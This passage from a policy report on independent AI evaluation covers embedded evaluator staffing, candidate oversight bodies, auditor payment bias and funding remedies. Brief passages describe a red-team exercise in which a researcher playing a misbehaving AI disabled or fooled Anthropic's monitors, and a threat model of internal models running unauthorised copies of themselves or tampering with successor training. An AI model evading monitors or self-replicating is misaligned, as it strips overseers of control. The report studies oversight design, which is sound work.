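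At $400,000 each, 48 people would cost $19.2 million a year. METR's new commitments could cover that for about three years and eight months if METR did nothing else. CAISSI's annual budget would cover barely half a year. Donors could therefore probably pay for a first round of embedded teams, but finding the people may be harder. METR has six staff at Anthropic, a number equal to almost a quarter of its named technical staff, and has also agreed to do two assessments at OpenAI.

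Teams might not need to stay all year. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for a permanent presence on the grounds that serious problems can arise long before release. A model that a company uses internally might try to run copies of itself without permission or tamper with the training of its successor, and tests of the finished model would come too late to catch this.

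METR's Frontier Risk Report suggests a method that needs fewer people. The report covered four developers over a set period, and METR considers repeating such company-wide assessments more promising than examining one model at each release. On the same assumptions, this method would need only eight people if one six-person team spent two months a year with each of six developers. But the team would miss whatever happened at a company during the other ten months, and the same people would see the secrets of six competitors.

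### Can six people cover a large laboratory?

After Anthropic announced its agreement with METR, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Employee-level access means having as much to read as an employee does, including internal risk reviews, training records, incident reports and test results. Krell argues that a small team that also has to design its own tests would spend most of its time keeping up with this material and would leave something important unread.

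He also thinks Anthropic's comparison with bank examiners weakens its case, because large banks get teams of resident examiners with rotating staff and decades of practice. He would still rather have METR's team there than not. He calls the arrangement a pilot and wants the number of embedded evaluators to grow as models become more capable.

The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in supports his worry about volume. The three investigators had at most 18 person-days on site and relied heavily on AI agents. According to Mother Jones, one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' output was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand." AI could eventually let a small team read far more, but in this investigation it also produced more output for the team to check.

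A small team can do good work on a narrow question. METR's progress report describes one researcher's three-week attack on Anthropic's monitoring software. The researcher played the part of a misbehaving AI model and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also been able to read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that current models, whose reasoning is easier to watch, would find it very hard to do the same.

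For METR's November study of how fast Anthropic's AI development is accelerating, four researchers spent 11 weeks at the company, or 44 person-weeks on one question (Mother Jones, *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?*, 2026). Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for about 17 weeks to investigate four areas, or around 26 person-weeks for each (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026).

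Six posts filled all year provide 312 person-weeks, enough to answer between seven and 12 questions at these rates if the team did nothing else. That is useful but well short of an audit of the whole company. Krell and the pilots' supporters therefore disagree less than they seem to, as long as the evaluators report which questions they didn't reach. If the developer chooses the questions, it can direct even good investigations away from its weakest area.

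Academics would bring questions that evaluators don't have time for, and most don't need to work inside a company. But someone would have to handle their applications. Anthropic sometimes gets thousands in a week. If 2,000 arrived and each took half an hour to read, reading them all would take 1,000 hours, or a full week for 25 people. A coordinating body that welcomed academics might have to put as much effort into selecting applicants as into checking models.

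### Which jobs each candidate could do

The last table rates the shared bodies on the six functions of coordination. The ratings are judgements about capacity alone and assume that developers cooperate. "Now" means the body already performs the function or something close to it, "with" is followed by the main thing it would have to add, and "no" means it would have to become a different kind of organisation. Single developers aren't listed because each can perform all six functions for its own models, though rivals would hardly trust it to do so for theirs.

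| Candidate | Write terms | Decide who qualifies | Decide each request | Host access | Check compliance | Settle disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Now | With vetting staff | With scientific reviewers | No | With engineers | With arbitrators |
| METR and similar evaluators | Now | With vetting staff | With extra reviewers | No | Now, for a few projects | With arbitrators |
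| UK AI Security Institute | Now | With vetting staff | With an academic review panel | With secure workspace for guests | Now, for a few projects | With arbitrators |
| CAISSI | Now | With money for an accreditation scheme | With money for reviewers | With several times its budget | With more engineers | With arbitrators |
| EU AI Office | Now | Now, for its own experts; with more caseworkers for others | With more caseworkers | With secure computers | With more engineers | With arbitrators |
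| NAIRR | With evaluation specialists | With security checks | Now for ordinary access; with safety reviewers for deep access | Now for open models; with much stronger security for closed ones | With engineers | With arbitrators |

Hosting is the most expensive job. The specialised chips for the four researchers' eight-week study would cost $64,512 if they ran around the clock. Chips for a hundred such studies a year would cost about $6.5 million, or 65% of CAISSI's budget, excluding engineers and security. But a coordinating body doesn't have to host anything, because developers already run their own models securely, and researchers can send them code or work at their offices.

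If developers do the hosting, compliance checks become more important, because researchers depend on the company to supply the model it promised. The evaluators and the UK institute have staff who can check this, but who already have other work. Under the basic staffing assumptions, embedded teams alone would occupy nearly half the independent specialists. A body that took on compliance would need its own engineers, recruited from the same small field.

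Handling disputes would take far fewer people, and any of the candidate bodies could afford it. If the coordinating body heard 50 complaints a year and an arbitrator spent three days on each, the work would take 150 working days, less than one full-time job. The body would still need several arbitrators on call to rule within five business days.

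## How the candidate bodies compare in legitimacy

Any of the candidate bodies could afford a few arbitrators, but the people affected might not accept their rulings. A researcher has little reason to trust someone the developer chose and pays, and a developer has little reason to trust one of its fiercest critics. Arguments about legitimacy tend to stay vague, so it helps to ask questions with answers that people can check:

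1. Who appoints the body's leaders?
2. Who pays for it?
3. Who has a vote on its rules?
4. Does it publish its rules and its refusals?
5. Can someone who loses a decision appeal?
6. Whom does the body answer to?
7. Do countries without frontier developers have a voice?

The table gives short answers for the main candidates. A dash means no clear public answer.

| Candidate | Appointed by | Paid by | Votes on rules | Rules and refusals public? | Appeal | Answers to | Other countries |
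|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single developer | The company | The company | The company | Some rules; refusals often unexplained | Within the company | Owners and courts | No voice |
| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies | Member companies | Member companies | Reports public; handles no requests | None described | Member companies | No voice |
| AI Evaluator Forum | Transluce founded and chairs it | — | Member organisations | AEF-1 public; handles no requests | None described | Its members | — |
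| UK AI Security Institute | British government | Taxpayers | British government | Methods public; testing terms mostly private | — | Ministers and Parliament | Through the International Network |
| CAISSI | US government | Taxpayers | US government | Guidance public; few details of agreements | — | The administration and Congress | Through the International Network |
| EU AI Office | European Commission | EU budget | Commission, which consults member states | Rules public | Courts, for developers | Commission, European Parliament and courts | EU members only |
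| NAIRR | National Science Foundation | Taxpayers, plus company donations | National Science Foundation | Application rules public; refusals — | — | The foundation and Congress | No; US-based researchers only |

Developers and their association do worst on legitimacy, because the companies that researchers would be studying appear in nearly every column of the table. The government bodies answer to elected politicians, but they give a rejected researcher no obvious place to complain. None of the seven bodies appears to publish a list of the requests it refuses.

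The last column gets little attention. Suppose a lecturer in Nairobi wants to know whether a model that refuses dangerous requests in English also refuses them in Swahili. NAIRR wouldn't support her, and the Forum's known members are all American companies. Most EU countries have no frontier developer but are represented on the AI Board, while Kenya is not. Kenya belongs to the International Network of AI institutes, but the Network writes guidance and doesn't arrange access. A coordinating body could reserve some awards for researchers in countries like Kenya and give the Network a seat when drafting rules. Developers would probably object more to giving researchers abroad access to a model's internals, because confidentiality agreements might be harder to enforce there.

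### How payment can bias an audit

Accountants have long examined the companies that pay them. Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had also earned millions of dollars from Enron in consulting fees. In Tech Policy Press, Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie write that Andersen ignored signs of fraud to avoid upsetting a valuable client. Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, stopped auditing public companies within a year of Enron's collapse. It had far more to lose than one client's fees, so a valuable reputation doesn't always keep an auditor honest.

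Payment can bias an evaluator's findings even if no one offers a bribe. Suppose an evaluator earns $2 million a year from a developer, and a harsh report would raise the chance of losing the contract by 40 percentage points. An honest but harsh report then has an expected cost of $800,000. Suppose also that the evaluator would lose $5 million in other business if someone exposed it for softening the report. With a 5% chance of exposure, softening the report has an expected cost of only $250,000, so the evaluator is better off doing it. A 20% chance of exposure would raise that cost to $1 million and make honesty the better choice.

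Evaluators who take no fees can face similar pressure. NPR quotes METR's disclosure that its work with non-public models and its free use of AI products give it an incentive to maintain "a cordial relationship with AI companies." Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that METR and Redwood acknowledged worrying about deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents, and that this worry shaped how they drafted, edited and redacted their report on the Hugging Face break-in. They stood by the report's findings.

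Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture is closer to Andersen's with Enron, since Anthropic and Accenture have other business together. Anthropic requires evaluators to be financially and operationally independent, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), but it pays Accenture directly. In AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic said it was doing so because the work was important and urgent, and that money should eventually come from "pooled or government sources". ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Accenture also plans to evaluate other developers, which would make it less dependent on any one of them.

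After the Enron scandal, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The board is a private nonprofit that decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and fines them. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), appoints its members, and compulsory fees fund it. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) recounts that three former SEC chairmen also wanted to require companies to change auditors regularly. Congress didn't adopt that requirement, and companies still choose and pay their own auditors.

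The Standards Authority that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are planning could have a public agency appoint its directors, as one does for the accounting board. The three companies could then fund the Authority without choosing who runs it. The government would have to agree, and changes of administration could then affect the Authority, as they have affected CAISSI.

### The Gujarat experiment

Credit ratings provide some evidence on whether an assessor's source of payment affects its judgments. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies plausibly had more business at stake. This pattern is consistent with payment biasing the ratings, though the agencies may have differed in other ways.

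Duflo and colleagues themselves ran a two-year experiment on auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state had required factories with high pollution potential to hire an auditor every year to measure their pollution. The going price for an audit was often lower than the cost of taking the measurements, so auditors were presumably skipping some of them. All 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions took part, and the researchers randomly assigned about half to a new system with four features:

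- A lottery determined which auditor each plant had to use.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- An independent agency returned unannounced to repeat some of the measurements. Auditors knew that each reading had a 20% chance of a check.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading within the legal limit, often only just within it. The new system cut these false reports by 23 percentage points, or 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from replacing bad auditors with good ones. Pollution from plants in the new system also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants. The research funder 3ie reports that Gujarat's regulator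 adopted random assignment and accuracy checks in January 2015.

The old system already had several of the safeguards that people now propose for AI evaluators. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit a plant more than three years in a row, and auditors could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. Auditors still filed many false reports. This suggests that rotation and registers like California's will achieve little if developers keep choosing and paying their evaluators and nobody checks the work.

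The experiment doesn't show which of the four features mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. AI evaluations are also harder to check than pollution measurements. Another team can measure a factory's waste again within a couple of weeks, but two competent AI evaluators may disagree about whether a test measures the right thing. A second team could still repeat the more mechanical measurements, such as how often a fixed version of a model gives a certain answer, but it would have more trouble checking a judgement that the overall risk is low.

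### Comparing embedded evaluators with bank examiners

According to Clubic, Anthropic compares METR's embedded team to the examiners whom regulators station in the largest banks, though it admits that the parallel isn't perfect. Both are continuously present, so they can watch a problem develop instead of reading about it in a finished report, and both can see records that the public doesn't.

METR has no legal authority over Anthropic. It can publish a warning, but it can't order Anthropic to stop a training run. Bank supervisors have more power. *The Case For Strong, Effective Banking Supervision*, by Federal Reserve governor Barr (2025), describes bank examiners' statutory duties, which include finding weaknesses before they threaten a bank's solvency. The Federal Reserve can also order a bank to correct unsafe practices.

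Bank examiners' pay is also more secure. Banks help fund supervision through compulsory fees, but a bank can't choose a cheaper examiner or stop paying after a bad report. METR relies on donors and free use of models, and Anthropic could end its payments to Accenture.

Examiners at large banks also rotate, as Jacob Krell pointed out in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Rotation keeps them from growing too close to one bank. In AI, it would send people who know one developer's secrets to work at a rival. Reuters reports that developers and evaluators have discussed barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Developers would probably want a gap between assignments too. METR already keeps its Anthropic team apart from its other staff, including those who work with Anthropic on other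 projects.

Unlike bank examiners, METR can publish its conclusions, and it is less exposed to a change of government. Reuters' *US regulators cancel bank exams as Trump rollback gathers pace* (2025) describes American regulators postponing, shrinking or cancelling bank examinations, partly because of staff shortages. Most of these examinations covered secondary matters such as climate risk, but supervisors also narrowed some examinations of critical issues. Two months later, Barr warned of growing pressure to reduce examiner coverage and weaken the ratings that supervisors give banks. Even if a statute stopped Anthropic from expelling an evaluator it dislikes, a later government could still tell the evaluator to look less closely.

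### Remedies and their costs

**Pooled funding.** Koivula and Tlaie propose that leading developers each pay 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. An independent nonprofit would run the fund and use it to choose and pay the assessors. In July 2025, each company's share would have been roughly $10 million to $50 million. Six companies would contribute $60 million to $300 million, at least three times the estimated $19.2 million a year for keeping six-person teams at six developers. The $19.2 million would pay for 48 specialists, to keep the 36 posts filled during holidays, training and other time off site. Anthropic says it wants pooled funding in the long run, so refusing would be awkward for it.

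The main drawback is concentrated power, since a fund that disliked an evaluator could put it out of business. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed embedded evaluators but said that a handful of entities shouldn't control oversight. Grants with fixed terms, or two competing funds, would reduce this risk. Koivula and Tlaie also want a protected channel for assessors to report interference, and sanctions for companies that retaliate. But a voluntary fund's strongest sanction might be expulsion, and an expelled company would no longer have to pay its contribution.

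Assigning evaluators by lottery prevents a developer from choosing a lenient one. But it works best when many evaluators can do the same job, as Gujarat's auditors could. SecureBio tests for biological risks and Goodfire analyses models' internals, so they can't easily replace each other. The coordinating body could hold a separate lottery for each specialty, but some specialties may have only two qualified evaluators, one of them with a conflict of interest. Developers would also have to check the security of organisations they didn't know, and a newly assigned evaluator would lack the knowledge METR gained from reviewing Anthropic's earlier reports.

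**Conflict-of-interest and cooling-off rules.** Sarbanes-Oxley bars an accounting firm from auditing a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on that company's audit for the firm within the past year. A similar rule for AI would address job offers, which AEF-1's checklist doesn't cover. But AI has far fewer specialists than accounting. Robin Bloomfield, who co-founded the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths in their careers. If a one-year rule excluded 40 of the 100 specialists assumed in the staffing estimate, keeping the 36 posts filled all year would require 48 of the remaining 60. The body could reduce the shortage by applying the full rule to team leaders and requiring only disclosure from everyone else.

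Cooling-off rules do not cover friendships between evaluators and AI company staff. METR has disclosed that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and that some people who worked directly on one evaluation had close personal relationships with company employees. Readers can take these ties into account only because METR disclosed them.

A public register of access requests would cost the least. Each entry could give the type of applicant, the model, the access requested, the decision, the reason and the number of days it took. A typical entry might read: "University group; activations from ten layers; 40 business days; refused on security grounds; 19 days." After a year, readers could see whether a developer refused academics more often than evaluators, or took longer to answer people studying discrimination than people studying weapons. Delaying publication by six months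 would protect unpublished research and release plans. Developers might respond by privately discouraging applications so that they had fewer refusals to report. Letting applicants add their own entries would make this harder.

### Each candidate's best answer

Developers' weakest point is that they judge complaints against themselves. Their best answer is that they can give up some of this power by contract, as Anthropic did with its veto over METR's findings. The Frontier Model Forum has to explain why companies should vote on the rules for examining them. It can reply that the rules will have no effect unless companies adopt them, and that its members are more likely to adopt rules they helped to write. This is a good reason to give companies some of the votes, but not all of them.

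Evaluators can point to their record when people doubt their independence from developers. Anthropic concluded in a February 2026 report that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic still gave METR more access in October. But other evaluations came with tighter terms. METR (2026) disclosed in its June post on GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required the right to review and approve the post. Readers can't tell what METR would have written without this condition.

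Government institutes are vulnerable to political interference, but voters can replace the politicians responsible, and legislators can question officials in public. Voters have no such power over a developer's board or a charity that funds evaluators. The EU AI Office will have to decide cases against companies, most of them based in the United States, and some people there will suspect it of protecting European business. It can point out that its powers cover only companies that offer their models in the EU, and that those companies can challenge its decisions in court.

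A new broker would have no electorate and no track record, so its best claim to legitimacy would be its rules. It could publish every refusal, let an outside panel hear appeals, and have scientific academies, consumer groups and developers each appoint some of its board members. NAIRR already uses peer review for larger proposals, but its reliance on donated credits would weaken its legitimacy in a dispute with a donor.

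### When people disagree about who is independent

Some disagreement would remain even if every candidate body answered all seven questions well, because the same fact can make one group trust an evaluator and another distrust it. METR grew out of the AI safety movement, which reassures many safety researchers that it takes the most severe risks seriously. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR addresses suspicion about payment by refusing money from AI companies and their executives, but Sacks could still object that METR and Anthropic think alike.

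Security expertise also divides opinion. Anthropic values government testers partly for their knowledge of cybersecurity and intelligence analysis. In October 2025 the UK institute appointed Adam Beaumont as interim director, according to Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun*. He had been head of AI at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. A developer might therefore trust the institute more with its model weights, while a researcher who studies surveillance might hesitate to describe her work in an application to it.

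A coordinating body could put people from all these groups on its board and give none of them a majority. The board members would then have to agree on who counts as independent before they could appoint any evaluator, which could take a long time if they included both Sacks and METR's supporters.
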